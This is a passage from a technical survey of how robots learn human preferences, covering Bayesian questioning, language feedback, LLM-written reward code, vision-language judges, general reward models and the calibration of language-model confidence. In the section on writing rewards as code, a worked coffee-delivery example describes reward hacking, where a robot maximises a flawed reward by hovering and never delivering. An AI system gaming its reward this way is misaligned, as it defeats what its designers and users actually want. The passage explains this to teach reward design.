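The robot can't learn from answers about the laptop alone how far the person would let the cup tilt to gain another unit of distance. Because of this, explanations had limited benefit in the simulations. With one underspecified feature, they helped at first, but the reward peaked after a few questions and then declined. With two such features, they made little difference.

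The decline comes partly from a limit on the weights, whose squares can't add up to more than 1. Suppose the true weights are 0.6 for the laptop and 0.8 for keeping the cup upright. A run of answers about the laptop might raise its estimated weight to 0.9. The cup's weight then can't exceed 0.44, and the robot will spill coffee to protect the laptop. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's attention again once the neglected feature is clear, but they haven't tested when to do so.

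Under the standard prior, explanations made robots do worse in the long run with simulated users, while robots with real users did better with explanations after ten questions. One possible reason is that the simulated users could weigh eight features as reliably as one, which real people can't do. Explanations may therefore make real people's answers more consistent, and the simulation leaves out this benefit.

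### A head start from words

If the person has already described what they want, the robot can begin with a better prior. Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein (2024), in *MAPLE*, use a language model to turn such a description into probabilities over preference weights, then update them with answers to comparisons:

P(weights | words, answers) ∝ P(answers | weights) × P(weights | words)

The Bradley-Terry model supplies the first factor. For the second, the program asks the language model several times for a set of weights and considers other weights less probable the farther they are, on average, from its replies:

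P(weights | words) ∝ exp(−b × average distance from the replies)

Suppose someone planning a family drive asks for a safe route, and the language model proposes safety weights of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. A weight of 0.8 differs from these by 0.07 on average, and a weight of 0.2 differs by 0.6. If the constant b is 5, a weight of 0.8 is about 14 times as probable as 0.2 before the person has compared any routes.

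The researchers tested MAPLE on route planning with real road maps and on a simulated household robot, using simulated users in both. After five answers in the household task, a method that learned from comparisons alone predicted 82% of new preferences correctly, and its policies cost 1.40 more than the best possible. MAPLE with Mistral-7B, a small open model, predicted 92% correctly and had an extra cost of 0.67. With GPT-4o-mini it predicted 83% correctly, but the extra cost rose to 3.90 because the model badly misjudged the weights for some instructions. These models date from 2024, but a newer model that confidently misread an instruction would harm the robot's policies in the same way.

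In the routing task, the comparison-only method nearly caught up in accuracy as it collected more answers, so words helped most at the start. Words alone also nearly determined the relative importance of the features, and further comparisons barely changed it.

MAPLE scores each question by the probability that the person will pick the worse option, averaged across the plausible weights, rather than by information gain. In the table of questions above, the useful question in the first row scores 0.1 and the toss-up scores 0.5, so MAPLE would ask the toss-up. This probably explains why, in the routing task, the simulated users could answer about 64% of randomly chosen questions but only 43% of the ones that MAPLE scored highest.

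The language model can also partly fix this problem by screening the questions. It reads the person's earlier comments about which questions were hard, then goes down the list until it finds one they can probably answer. This raised the share of answerable questions from 43% to 58%, which is still lower than with random choice, though a random question may be less informative. Mistral-7B was no better than chance at this screening, so the researchers used Gemini 1.5 Pro.

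### Interviews that produce rules

A language model can also conduct the whole conversation without using weights. In *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026) describe CLIPR, a system for requests such as "get me something to drink", which several available drinks would satisfy.

CLIPR starts with about ten sample requests and their options, without the answers. The language model looks for ways the options differ, such as hot or cold, and asks the user about those it can't settle from the conversation so far. When it judges that it has enough information, it writes a numbered list of rules, for example that drinks should always be cold and that caffeine is fine only in the morning.

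The program then tracks how often the user accepts its decisions. It considers asking again only when that rate falls unusually far below its past average. With the setting used in the experiments, an average of 80% and a standard deviation of 10 points would put the threshold at 65%. The program adopts a revised rule only if the new list does at least as well as the old one on the decisions made since the last revision.

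The table shows how often each method chose the option that fitted the user's preferences, averaged over four language models.

| Method | Kitchen requests | Tidying objects away | Fetching objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPR | 83% | 48% | 67% |
| Interview, kept as a transcript (GATE) | 64% | 34% | 60% |
| Correction after each decision (CIPHER) | 73% | 44% | 58% |
| Ten or so examples with answers | 83% | 38% | 27% |
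| No information about the user | 50% | 28% | 31% |

CLIPR also needed up to 96% fewer calls to a language model than CIPHER. Hyk and Saisubramanian attribute its lead over GATE to the written rules. But CLIPR could notice its mistakes and ask follow-up questions, while GATE asks everything before it acts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rules. Rules written by one language model usually worked for another, and sometimes worked better than the second model's own, which is better evidence that the rules help.

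In these tests, a language model played the user, following an invented list of preferences. In a further study, 30 people answered up to five questions about their kitchen preferences. CLIPR chose correctly 84% of the time on familiar kinds of request, compared with 70% for GATE and 61% for CIPHER. On unfamiliar kinds, it scored 87%, which wasn't significantly better than GATE's 85%. Of the participants, 96.7% agreed that the rules described their preferences accurately.

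People can read such rules, correct them, and transfer them to another robot. However, the tests only involved choosing from a written list, without a physical robot. "Prefer cold drinks" is enough to decide which cup to fetch, but a rule such as "keep away from the laptop" doesn't specify how much that matters. CLIPR also has no probabilities from which to compute information gain, and relies on the language model to decide when to stop asking.

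### Remarks about a single path

The robot can get numbers from everyday speech if it shows a person a trajectory and lets them say what should change, such as "move farther from the pan". Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, train two networks to do this. One turns a trajectory into a list of numbers, which is a point in an abstract space. The other, a pretrained language model called T5, turns a remark into an arrow in the same space. Each training example is a pair of trajectories and a phrase that describes how the second differs from the first. Training adjusts both networks until the arrow for "move faster" points from slower trajectories towards faster ones.

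When a person comments on a path, the program adds the remark's arrow to the path's point to get an imaginary improved path. It then infers that the person prefers the improved path to the original. Because they chose this remark over others, it also infers that they prefer the improved path to the ones those other remarks would have produced. Both comparisons take the Bradley-Terry form.

Suppose the space has only two dimensions, distance from the pan and speed, with reward weights w₁ and w₂ that both start at 0. "Move farther from the pan" is the arrow (1, 0) and "move faster" is (0, 1). The improved path differs from the original by w₁ in reward, and from the path that "move faster" would have produced by w₁ − w₂. The training loss is therefore

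loss = −log P(improved over original) − log P(improved over faster)

Both probabilities start at 0.5. One gradient step of size 1 moves w₁ to 1 and w₂ to −0.5. The first conclusion alone would have raised w₁ to 0.5 and left w₂ unchanged. The second adds that distance matters more than speed, but it also makes the robot slightly averse to speed, which the person never said. If they want more speed, they will have to make another remark to undo this.

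In a study with 10 people, a real robot arm had to take a spoon off its hook while avoiding a pan. Each person taught it once with 20 remarks and once with 20 comparisons. Average survey scores were 23.9% higher for remarks, and ratings of the learned behaviour were significantly better over the whole session (p < 0.05). Giving a remark, including typing it, took 11.3% less time than answering a comparison. In an overview of the group's work, Bıyık reports a much larger reduction, of nearly half.

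The method handles only remarks about the kinds of object and change in its training data, which for the real arm came from 321 trajectories. Each phrase in that data describes a single change. The paper leaves to future work any remark that doesn't say what to change, such as "be careful around that stove".

*Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extends the method so that the robot chooses which path to play. It uses the same information gain formula, with the user's possible remarks in place of A and B. If four complaints are equally likely and each would point to a different set of weights, the remark provides 2 bits of information, twice the most that a choice between two paths can provide.

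With 10 new participants, average survey scores were 8.31% higher when the robot chose paths by information gain than when it chose them at random. The difference in ratings of the learned behaviour was not statistically significant. The robot had only 32 paths to choose from and played 20 of them. If no path repeats, a random 20 will on average include 12 or 13 of those that information gain would have picked, so the test was unlikely to show a large difference. In simulation, with hundreds of paths, the robot learned faster when it chose by information gain.

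### Asking why

A robot that only asks for comparisons can learn more from each one by also asking for the reason. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun et al., 2024) asks people which of two options is better, which features decided it, and which option is better on those features. The method uses these reasons to create more data, whereas ReCouPLe uses them to split up the reward. It assumes that any feature the person didn't mention didn't affect the choice, so swapping the two options' values for that feature shouldn't change the answer.

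Suppose the options differ in six features and the person mentions one. The program can swap any combination of the other five, which produces 31 extra comparisons from a single answer. But people don't always mention every feature they care about. Someone who sees two paths with an upright cup won't mention the cup, however much they care about spills. The program limits the risk of treating such a feature as unimportant by swapping only the values in the two options. Since both cups are upright, swapping them changes nothing, and the robot doesn't wrongly learn that spills are fine.

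The researchers tested the method on choosing mushrooms with six features, and on booking flights, with descriptions that real people had written. The method needed fewer comparisons than plain choices did in both tasks. It helped most in the mushroom task when only one feature mattered, since that leaves the most features to swap. The tests didn't involve a robot, and each option was a fixed list of features instead of a motion. When a real arm changes the cup's distance from the laptop, it usually changes the cup's height and angle too.

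### What answering costs people

Merker and colleagues compared the workload of explained questions with that of the explained demonstrations in their earlier study, using a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. Physical demand was 3.8 for questions and 31.7 for demonstrations (p = 0.002). Overall workload was 17.4 against 24.2, which wasn't a significant difference, and without the physical part the two were nearly equal. Questions *without* an explanation scored about 25. Choosing between two videos was therefore about as much work as moving a robot arm by hand, until the robot said what to look for. (The demonstrations came from a different group of 12 people, so this is only a rough comparison.)

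Other studies compared other pairs of methods, so their results don't fit on one scale.

| Kind of answer | Compared with | Difference for the user | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed remark on one path | Choosing between two | 11.3% less time per answer; 6 of 10 found it convenient, against 8 of 10 for choosing | 10 |
| Choice with the features that decided it | Choice alone | No significant increase in time or frustration | 24 |
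| Choice with a verdict on every feature | Choice alone | Significantly more time and frustration | 24 |
| Interview and occasional follow-ups (CLIPR) | Correcting each decision (CIPHER) | Lower ratings for effort and frustration | 30 |

The result in the second row is weaker than it looks. Peng and colleagues had only 12 people for each kind of question, so they could have missed a moderate increase. Participants also had a written reward function listing what to value, which makes giving a reason easier than it would be for someone still working out what they like.

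Short answers can be informative if the robot prepares the question well. In *ProCompNav*, Kwon, Lee and colleagues (2026) study a simulated robot that has to find one particular cabinet in a building with several. An earlier method asks open-ended questions about each cabinet as the robot finds it. Their method first collects up to five candidates, then asks yes-or-no questions that divide them, such as whether the target cabinet is metal. If the candidates are equally likely and the answers reliable, a question that splits five candidates into two and three provides 0.97 bits of information, close to the one-bit maximum for a yes-or-no question.

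On one set of buildings, the robot found the right object 23.7% of the time with yes-or-no questions, compared with 10.5% for the open-ended method. It asked more questions (2.2 compared with 1.2), but the simulated user's replies totalled about 4 tokens instead of 110. In separate studies, human participants preferred the yes-or-no questions, and preferred to get them all at once rather than be interrupted repeatedly.

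Information gain alone isn't enough to choose between these kinds of question, because it doesn't account for the user's effort. A comparison that yields 0.5 bits in ten seconds is a better use of someone's time than a remark that yields 1 bit in a minute. A robot that asks for help when it is unsure of its plan faces the same trade-off. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' assistant subtracts a burden for each question, but someone has to set the size of that burden. The studies here suggest that it depends on how the robot words the question as well as on what it asks.

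## Can a language model write the reward or judge the behaviour?

Ten well-chosen questions can determine a few preference weights, but training a policy by trial and error requires a score for every motion the robot tries. There are often millions of these, too many for a person to score. A language model can instead write the reward as code or judge the behaviour.

### Writing the reward as code

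In 2023 Minae Kwon and others described the behaviour they wanted in a prompt and used a language model's judgments as the reward. Text2Reward then had a model write the reward function in code, based on the simulator's source code and ongoing human feedback. NVIDIA's Eureka revised the reward code automatically. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) review these methods in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* and report that Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on most of the tasks it was tested on.

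The later systems repeat a loop:

1. The language model reads about the task and the robot, then writes one or more candidate reward functions.
2. A reinforcement learning program trains a policy on each candidate.
3. The language model receives the results, or a person's comments on them, and writes improved versions.

Eureka writes candidate reward functions in batches and keeps the best of each batch. Its summary for the language model includes how each reward term changed during training, which helps show which terms have little effect on the policy.

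For the coffee task, a first attempt might look like this, with distances in metres:

```python
def reward(cup, laptop, goal):
    delivery = -distance(cup, goal)
    safety = min(distance(cup, laptop), 0.5)
    return delivery + 2 * safety
```

Suppose the person is working at the laptop and wants the cup 0.2 metres from it. With the cup in the right place, the robot receives a reward of 0 + 2 × 0.2, or 0.4, at every step. If it holds the cup 0.3 metres farther from the laptop, it receives −0.3 + 2 × 0.5, or 0.7. A policy that maximises this reward will never deliver the coffee. When a robot scores well in a way the designer didn't intend, researchers call it *reward hacking*.

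If the person complains, the language model might add a bonus of 1 for each step the cup spends within 5 centimetres of the goal. The robot then earns 1.4 for having the cup in the right place, and it delivers the coffee. But the code still has no term for keeping the cup upright, so pouring the coffee out on the way doesn't reduce the reward. The loop will fix that only if someone mentions the spills or the measure of success includes them.

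Eureka relies on a person to define the measure of success. Cardenoso and Caarls tried to remove this step with LEARN-Opt. Its language model reads a plain description of the task, writes its own measure and uses it to choose among candidate rewards. They ran LEARN-Opt and Eureka ten times each on five simulated tasks, then trained new policies on each final reward with four new random seeds.

| Task and measure | Simulator's own reward | Eureka, average of ten | LEARN-Opt, average of ten | Eureka, best of ten | LEARN-Opt, best of ten |
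|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged "ant", speed | 7.04 | 5.55 | 5.30 | 7.82 | 8.07 |
| Humanoid, speed | 5.79 | 3.99 | 4.46 | 5.90 | 5.42 |
| Cabinet, share of steps with drawer open | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| Quadcopter, distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Balancing a pole, error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 5.02 | 5.59 | 4.52 | 3.40 |

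On every task, the language model's rewards were on average worse than the one that came with the simulator. The best of its ten was usually better than the simulator's, but the researchers picked it using their own hand-written measures and the same four seeds they then reported, so part of its lead may be luck. A user without such a measure wouldn't know which of the ten to keep.

The search also takes a lot of training. Each run trained a policy on each of 40 candidates, so ten runs required 400 policies, which is practical only in simulation. The researchers tested mostly small, cheap models from 2025, and current models would probably write better first drafts.

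### Two judges for one comparison

Some qualities, such as the neatness of a folded cloth, are easier to recognise than to write down. A vision-language model can compare pairs of clips of the robot, and a network can then learn a reward from these comparisons with the same Bradley-Terry loss that Christiano and colleagues used for human comparisons.

Comparing images seems to work better than scoring each one by how closely it matches a description of the goal. *CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026) tested both approaches on seven simulated tasks. Policies trained by RL-VLM-F, a 2024 method that compares single images, succeeded 56.8% of the time, versus 4.8% for policies trained on the matching scores.

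A single image can't show how a motion unfolded, however, and a list of numbers doesn't show clearly where things are. *PRIMT* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses GPT-4o as two separate judges. One reads each trajectory as text, with lists of numbers such as the gripper's height over time. The other looks at key frames from moments when the robot pauses, moves abruptly or begins a new phase.

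Each judge answers several times, with the two trajectories in shuffled order, and the majority decides. The program also computes a confidence:

confidence = ½ × average stated confidence of the majority + ½ × share of answers in the majority

If three of five answers favour trajectory A with an average stated confidence of 0.9, the result is 0.45 + 0.30, or 0.75.

When the judges disagree, PRIMT uses *probabilistic soft logic*, a method in which rules can be partly true and the program picks the answer that breaks them least. One rule favours the visual judge if it is confident and the two trajectories look different. Another favours the text judge if it is confident and one trajectory is much jerkier than the other. A third favours making no choice if neither judge is confident.

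Suppose the visual judge picks A with confidence 0.75, and the visual difference scores 0.9. The text judge picks B with confidence 0.8, and the difference in jerkiness scores 0.6. Soft logic adds the two numbers for each rule and subtracts 1, which gives the case for A a strength of 0.65 and the case for B 0.4. Choosing A breaks B's rule by 0.4, and choosing B breaks A's rule by 0.65. If the rules have equal weight, the program chooses A.

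### Making better trajectories to compare

Early in training the robot mostly flails, and comparing two clips of flailing gives little information, even with a perfect judge. Before training starts, PRIMT has a language model write short programs for the task and runs them from different starting positions. The resulting trajectories only have to differ enough from the robot's own attempts to make the comparisons easy, so they needn't be good.

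During training, the language model also edits trajectories. A verdict on a whole clip doesn't show which moment decided it, so the model picks a moment that it thinks mattered and makes it slightly worse, for example by delaying the gripper. It leaves the rest alone, apart from smoothing a few neighbouring steps. If the text judge agrees that the edited version is worse, the reward network trains on the pair with an extra loss:

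extra loss = Σ over edited steps of log(1 + exp(r(edited) − r(original))) + Σ over other steps of (r(original) − r(edited))²

Suppose the network gives the original 0.8 more reward in total, but all of that difference falls on a step next to the edited one. The Bradley-Terry model gives the right answer a probability of 0.69 regardless of which step gets the credit. The extra loss does depend on the step. It is log 2 + 0.8², or 1.33, in this case, and falls to 0.37 if the network moves the whole difference to the edited step.

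This helps only if the language model picked the moment that mattered. It also edits the recorded numbers directly, so an edited trajectory may be physically impossible.

Wang and colleagues tested PRIMT on two simulated locomotion tasks and six object-handling tasks, with five training runs for each. It learned faster and performed better by the end than earlier methods that used only text or only images. It came close to a version trained with perfect labels from the benchmark's own reward functions, and beat it on sweeping an object into a target and on inserting a peg, probably because that version lacked the added trajectories.

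Giving one model the text and images together in a single prompt worked poorly, and so did replacing the soft-logic rules with simply taking the more confident judge's answer. Newer models may handle mixed inputs better than GPT-4o did, which may make parts of this method unnecessary. Using the smaller GPT-4o-mini cut costs by 94% but reduced performance by 16% to 26%. The researchers also had a real robot arm lift and stack blocks.

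### Adding judged rewards to written ones

Ni and colleagues combine the two routes. They begin with a simulated robot that must hammer in a nail. If the language model's candidate reward functions are compared only on task completion, the one that puts the most weight on the nail's position wins, and the robot may learn to hit the nail with the hammer's handle.

CoRe instead keeps pairs of clips judged by Gemini 2.0 Flash, and chooses the candidate whose scores match the most verdicts. In the coffee example, suppose Gemini rates a clip in which the cup arrives above one in which it hovers 0.3 metres away. The first version of the code scores the arriving cup 0.4 and the hovering cup 0.7, which contradicts the verdict. The version with the bonus scores them 1.4 and 0.7, which matches it. This check is quick because it doesn't require training a policy on every candidate.

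A second reward covers what the code misses. A network that takes images as input produces this reward, and it learns from the same verdicts. The vision-language model also rates how much each frame mattered, and training penalises the network if it distributes its rewards over the clip differently from those ratings. The robot's total reward is the sum of the code's reward and the network's, each limited to the range from −0.5 to 0.5.

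The table shows success rates on seven simulated tasks, with three training runs per task. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the reward code for Eureka, Text2Reward and CoRe.

| Reward | Average over seven tasks | Hammer task |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 75.5% | 33.3% |
| Text2Reward | 74.2% | 32.0% |
| RL-VLM-F | 56.8% | 72.7% |
| CoRe, written part only | 83.4% | 54.0% |
| CoRe, judged part only | 59.0% | 49.3% |
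| CoRe, both parts | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| Benchmark's own detailed reward | 99.3% | 97.3% |

The written reward gets the robot close enough to success for the comparisons to be informative, and the judged reward then corrects errors in the code. Ni and colleagues moved the simulated policies to a real arm, where CoRe's policy hammered successfully in 80% of 20 attempts and the next best policy in 35%.

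Gemini picked the clip closer to completing the task 51.5% of the time, picked the wrong one 15.0% of the time and otherwise gave no preference. CoRe did well despite these errors, but the judged part of its reward learned only about objects, because the researchers made the robot arm transparent in the training images. That part therefore can't capture a preference about the arm itself, such as how near its elbow comes to someone's face.

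### One reward model for many robots

PRIMT and CoRe train a new reward network for every task. A general-purpose reward model takes a video and an instruction, and is meant to work for tasks and robots that were not in its training data. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) builds one from a vision-language model with about four billion parameters. Its training data contains over a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot body, along with videos of people, simulations and many failed attempts.

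Failures are hard to use because nobody has labelled how much progress the robot had made at each moment. Robometer gets around this by adding three losses:

total loss = preference loss + progress loss + success loss

The progress loss uses successful demonstrations and assumes steady progress. In an eight-frame video, the target is 1/8 for the first frame, 1/2 for the fourth and 1 for the last. The success loss trains the model to recognise when the task is complete. The preference loss needs only two videos, one known to be better than the other.

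Liang and colleagues generate those pairs automatically. Some pairs show a success and a failure at the same task. Others show two different tasks with an instruction that fits only one. The rest show a successful video and a copy in which part of the action runs backwards, as if the robot were undoing its work.

They tested the model on 976 new trajectories from three institutions, measuring how well it ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task. A score of 1 means every pair is in the right order, and 0 means as many pairs are right as wrong. The model scored 0.31 when trained on progress alone. Adding preferences raised this to 0.54, and adding the failed attempts raised it to 0.64, or about 82% of pairs in the right order if there are no ties. RoboReward, an earlier model that rates progress from 1 to 5, scored 0.50.

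The researchers then used Robometer's scores to improve π₀, a pretrained vision-language-action model, on a real arm. The success rate on one task rose from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes of practice, compared with 55% when RoboReward supplied the scores. RoboReward often gave the highest score for picking up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake.

### Progress is not preference

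Robometer can detect that the coffee has arrived, but it has little basis for predicting which route the person would have preferred. Suppose one successful video shows the direct path over the laptop and another shows the detour around it. Both get the same targets, rising from 1/8 to 1, and the program wouldn't use them as a preference pair because neither counts as the worse outcome. Someone could add "keep clear of the laptop" to the instruction, but the training doesn't specifically teach the model to give a lower score to a successful delivery that ignores such a condition.

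PRIMT and CoRe learn from judgements of behaviour, but these come from a pretrained model that is given a task description and nothing about a particular user. Neither method was checked against human choices. In CoRe, "human-level" performance is defined relative to the benchmark's detailed reward.

A user's priorities could enter more naturally if the judge assessed each quality separately. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MAPL*, have a language model compare the gaits of a simulated four-legged robot on speed, stability and smoothness. A network learns a score for each, and the program adds them up:

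total score = 1.5 × speed + 1.0 × stability + 0.1 × smoothness

The weight on smoothness rises to 0.25 on stairs and among obstacles. The resulting policies did at least as well as those trained on an expert's reward. Chen and colleagues set the weights by hand, but their formula has the same linear form as the reward for the coffee task. A robot could therefore learn the weights from its user's comparisons, while the language model judges how smooth or stable each motion was.

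Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026; a different Wang) report a direct check against people in *TrustRoboReward*. They trained a small model on GPT-5-mini's scores and comparisons of robot videos. The scores and comparisons contradicted each other for about 20% of pairs, so their program treats the comparisons as correct and adjusts the scores to fit. If two videos have scores of 3 and 2 but the comparison favours the second, the program averages the scores to 2.5 and rounds both up to 3.

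On 1,000 examples that people had rated, the trained model's comparisons had a correlation of 0.55 with the human ratings, and its scores 0.42. RoboReward's correlations were 0.49 and 0.38. This supports asking models to compare rather than score, although 0.55 is only moderate agreement. The human raters were annotators judging recorded examples, so the test doesn't show whether the model can predict what a particular user wants.

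| System | Source of its training judgements | What the researchers checked the judgements or scores against |
|---|---|---|
| PRIMT | GPT-4o | Benchmark reward functions |
| CoRe | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Degree of task completion |
| Robometer | Mostly automatic labels from task outcomes | Ranking of failures, partial successes and successes |
| TrustRoboReward | GPT-5-mini, with some expert corrections | Human ratings |

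### When reward models are too generous

Most robot datasets consist of successful demonstrations, because researchers collect demonstrations for policies to imitate and discard the failures. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) argues that reward models trained on such data give high scores to behaviour that people reject.

One of their videos shows a robot told to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hits the bowl, but the scores from all three reward models they tested keep rising. In another video, a robot spills some nuts while pouring them onto a plate, and the scores from two of the models keep rising.

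For a larger test, Tian and colleagues used RoboArena, a project in which evaluators at several sites run robot policies and score the results from 0 to 100. They measured how often each reward model ranked two attempts at the same task in the same order as the evaluator. The models were ReWiND, which learns from artificially altered successes; GVL, which used GPT-5 to estimate progress in this test; and Dopamine, a vision-language model with extra training on progress. The test did not include Robometer.

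On picking up and placing objects, the three models agreed with the evaluators on 72% to 77% of pairs. On using tools they agreed on 52% to 62%, where guessing would give 50%, so they are unreliable on subtle tasks. Agreement on pairs can't show whether the models are too generous, because adding 20 points to every score would not change the order. The evidence for generosity comes mainly from the individual videos.

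The proposed remedy is to collect and share examples of failures, clumsy execution and dangerous contact. Tian and colleagues tried this on a small scale by adding examples of failures to GVL's prompt. Written descriptions made almost no difference. Adding videos improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding a score for each moment of the failure improved it by about 10% even on pouring and tool use. The examples came from the same tasks as the test, so the experiment doesn't show whether examples from one setting help a model recognise different failures elsewhere.

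Tian and colleagues consider several objections. Vision-language models have seen many accidents on the internet, but apparently not enough robot failures labelled with human verdicts. Video doesn't record force or touch, but people can spot these mistakes from the same videos. A model could instead report when it is unsure, but researchers would need examples of bad behaviour to measure how often the model accepts it.

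The objection in favour of checkable rules is stronger, because a rule such as "never bring the cup within 20 centimetres of the laptop" needs no examples of spilled coffee, and a language model could write it. Tian and colleagues reply that such rules have been hard to extend to the full complexity of the real world, and they expect rules to complement learned rewards. Rules also suit personal preferences better than a shared collection of failures does. Coffee drinkers disagree about whether a robot should carry a cup over a laptop, so anyone labelling a clip of this would have to identify whose opinion the label records.

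### Which failures are worth collecting?

Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026), in *The Right Kind of Wrong*, tested the remedy on Robometer. They gave it extra training on successes and failures from five tabletop tasks, comparing four sources of failures: mistakes an operator guided the arm through by hand, π₀'s own mistakes, mistakes a person acted out without a robot, and mistakes generated in a simulator. They then used each version of Robometer to improve π₀ on three of the tasks, with 20 trials per task.

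The robot succeeded in 40% of trials on average with the original Robometer and in 60% to 73.3% with the retrained versions. The version retrained on hand-guided mistakes did best, but with only 60 trials per version, the differences between the four sources could easily be chance. It is therefore reasonable to start with the sources that take less effort.

The biggest problem was in stacking cups, where some cups were already stacked when the robot began. The original Robometer gave a progress score of about 0.5 before anything had moved, and practising with that reward reduced π₀'s success from 45% to 5%. Liang and colleagues, by contrast, reported large gains with the same reward model. The difference suggests that a general-purpose reward needs checking on each new task.

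More failures didn't always help. Training on ten of π₀'s own attempts per task improved Robometer's rankings about as much as training on five hand-guided trajectories, but training on twenty made them worse than with no extra training. Simulated failures also became harmful at 25 to 30 per task. Larger sets meant longer training, so the researchers can't tell whether the amount of data or the length of training caused this.

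The study also covers only part of what Tian and colleagues asked for. Its labels run from 0 for no real progress to 1 for a completed task, so they describe an unfinished task better than a finished one that someone would find unsafe or unpleasant. A person told the learning program whether each attempt had succeeded, so Robometer wasn't the only source of reward.

Thiruvenkadam and colleagues then compared the rankings with the robot's results across 15 combinations of reward and task. The correlation between ranking quality and the robot's success was 0.40, which wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.139). The rankings revealed the broken reward for stacking cups, but they couldn't reliably predict which of the better rewards would train the best policy.

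## Can a language model's probabilities be trusted?

A Bayesian update is accurate only if its likelihoods are. When the coffee drinker said "mind the laptop", the robot multiplied its odds by an invented factor of ten, which raised the probability of "careful" from 0.64 to 0.95. If careful people are only twice as likely as indifferent ones to say this, the probability should have risen to just 0.78. The robot would then be wrong more than one time in five, rather than the one time in twenty that its estimate implies.

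Only the ratios between likelihoods matter, and a language model can make them too extreme. Suppose two remarks each favour a hypothesis by 3 to 1, but the model's probabilities are too sharp, so each ratio is squared to 9 to 1. After both remarks, the robot's odds are 81 to 1 when they should be 9 to 1.

### Sentence probabilities, stated confidence and repeated answers

CLIPS uses the probability of a sentence, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words). This product shrinks as sentences get longer. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a four-token sentence has a probability of about 0.06 and an eight-token one about 0.004. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) points out that sentence probability is therefore a poor way to choose between plans with different wording. CLIPS largely avoids this problem because it scores the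 same sentence under different commands, so the length doesn't change.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used OpenAI's curie and davinci-002 because they were *base models*, which have learned only to predict text, and gave more diffuse probabilities. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) cites evidence that later training with reinforcement learning can degrade a model's calibration. But diffuse probabilities aren't necessarily accurate. A model that assigned the same probability to every request under every command would be useless, even though its probabilities would be as diffuse as possible.

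QuickLAP instead asks the model to state its confidence as a number between 0 and 1. A program can also ask the same question repeatedly and count the answers, as Merker and colleagues do when they ask GPT-5.2 ten times whether the apple matters. But counting can give the right answer a probability of zero, which Bayes' rule can't raise. This happened in some scenarios when Ren and colleagues collected 20 answers per question. An option with a true probability of 5% will be missing from 20 independent answers 36% of the time.

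A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, so *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends that researchers specify which one they are testing.

### How well calibrated are they?

Studies disagree about which measure of a language model's confidence is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites one study that favoured stated confidence, one that favoured token probabilities for less common questions, and one that favoured agreement between repeated answers. It also shows that which measure does best can depend on how researchers compare them, even when the answers are identical.

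Small models are especially bad at stating their confidence. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with three to nine billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), extra training reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 17.6 to 9.7 percentage points on familiar kinds of question, and from 30.5 to 18.2 on unfamiliar ones, which a robot in a new kitchen will often face. Confidence here was the average that the model stated across several matching answers.

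There is less evidence from robot tasks. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested four VLAs in simulation, with 500 trials for each set of tasks. They used the average probability a model assigned to its chosen movements as its confidence that it would complete the task. Calibration improved sharply until about halfway through the task, then levelled off or got worse. A policy can still assign a high probability to its next movement after it has knocked over a wine bottle and failed the task.

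The wording of the instruction also affected confidence. When Zollo and Zemel averaged the confidence over 20 rephrasings, calibration error fell in five of six settings, by up to roughly 40%. They tested predictions of whether the robot would succeed at what it was told to do, not predictions of what a person wants, which are harder to test because someone has to know what the person wants.

Researchers have also tested whether language models can do the updating themselves. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable base models came closer to Bayes' rule. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), models that answered without reasoning were far from the correct posterior after only a few pieces of evidence. Reasoning greatly reduced the error, and the remaining error came from arithmetic mistakes. CLIPS and QuickLAP avoid such mistakes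 by using an ordinary program for the arithmetic. However, *From Prompts to Posteriors* could measure error because the correct posterior was known, while nobody knows the correct likelihood for a phrase like "mind the laptop".

QuickLAP depends heavily on the language model's stated confidence. Abi Nader and colleagues assume that the model's proposed shifts are right on average and that its confidence reflects real uncertainty. In the cone example, the feature difference was 0.5 and the proposed shift was 2. With a confidence of 0.5, the weight rises by 1.25. With a confidence of 0.9, it rises by 1.98, and the driver's steering has almost no influence. The prompt includes an instruction to be conservative, but this doesn't calibrate the model's confidence. The researchers call calibrating language models an open challenge and suggest deliberately altering the confidence values to see how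 much the results suffer.

### Counting the same clue twice

Suppose a driver steers away from a cone, and two explanations are equally likely beforehand: the driver cares about cones, or just wants to change lanes. Steering away is three times as likely under the first explanation, so the odds are now 3 to 1 that the driver cares about cones, a probability of 0.75. The driver also shouts "AHH!", which is equally likely under both explanations, so the odds should stay at 3 to 1.

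But the language model's input also includes the correction. If the program queries the model about what the driver wants, the output may reasonably favor cones as the explanation by 3 to 1. A program that treats this output as new evidence counts the correction twice, multiplying 3 by 3 to get odds of 9 to 1, a probability of 0.9.

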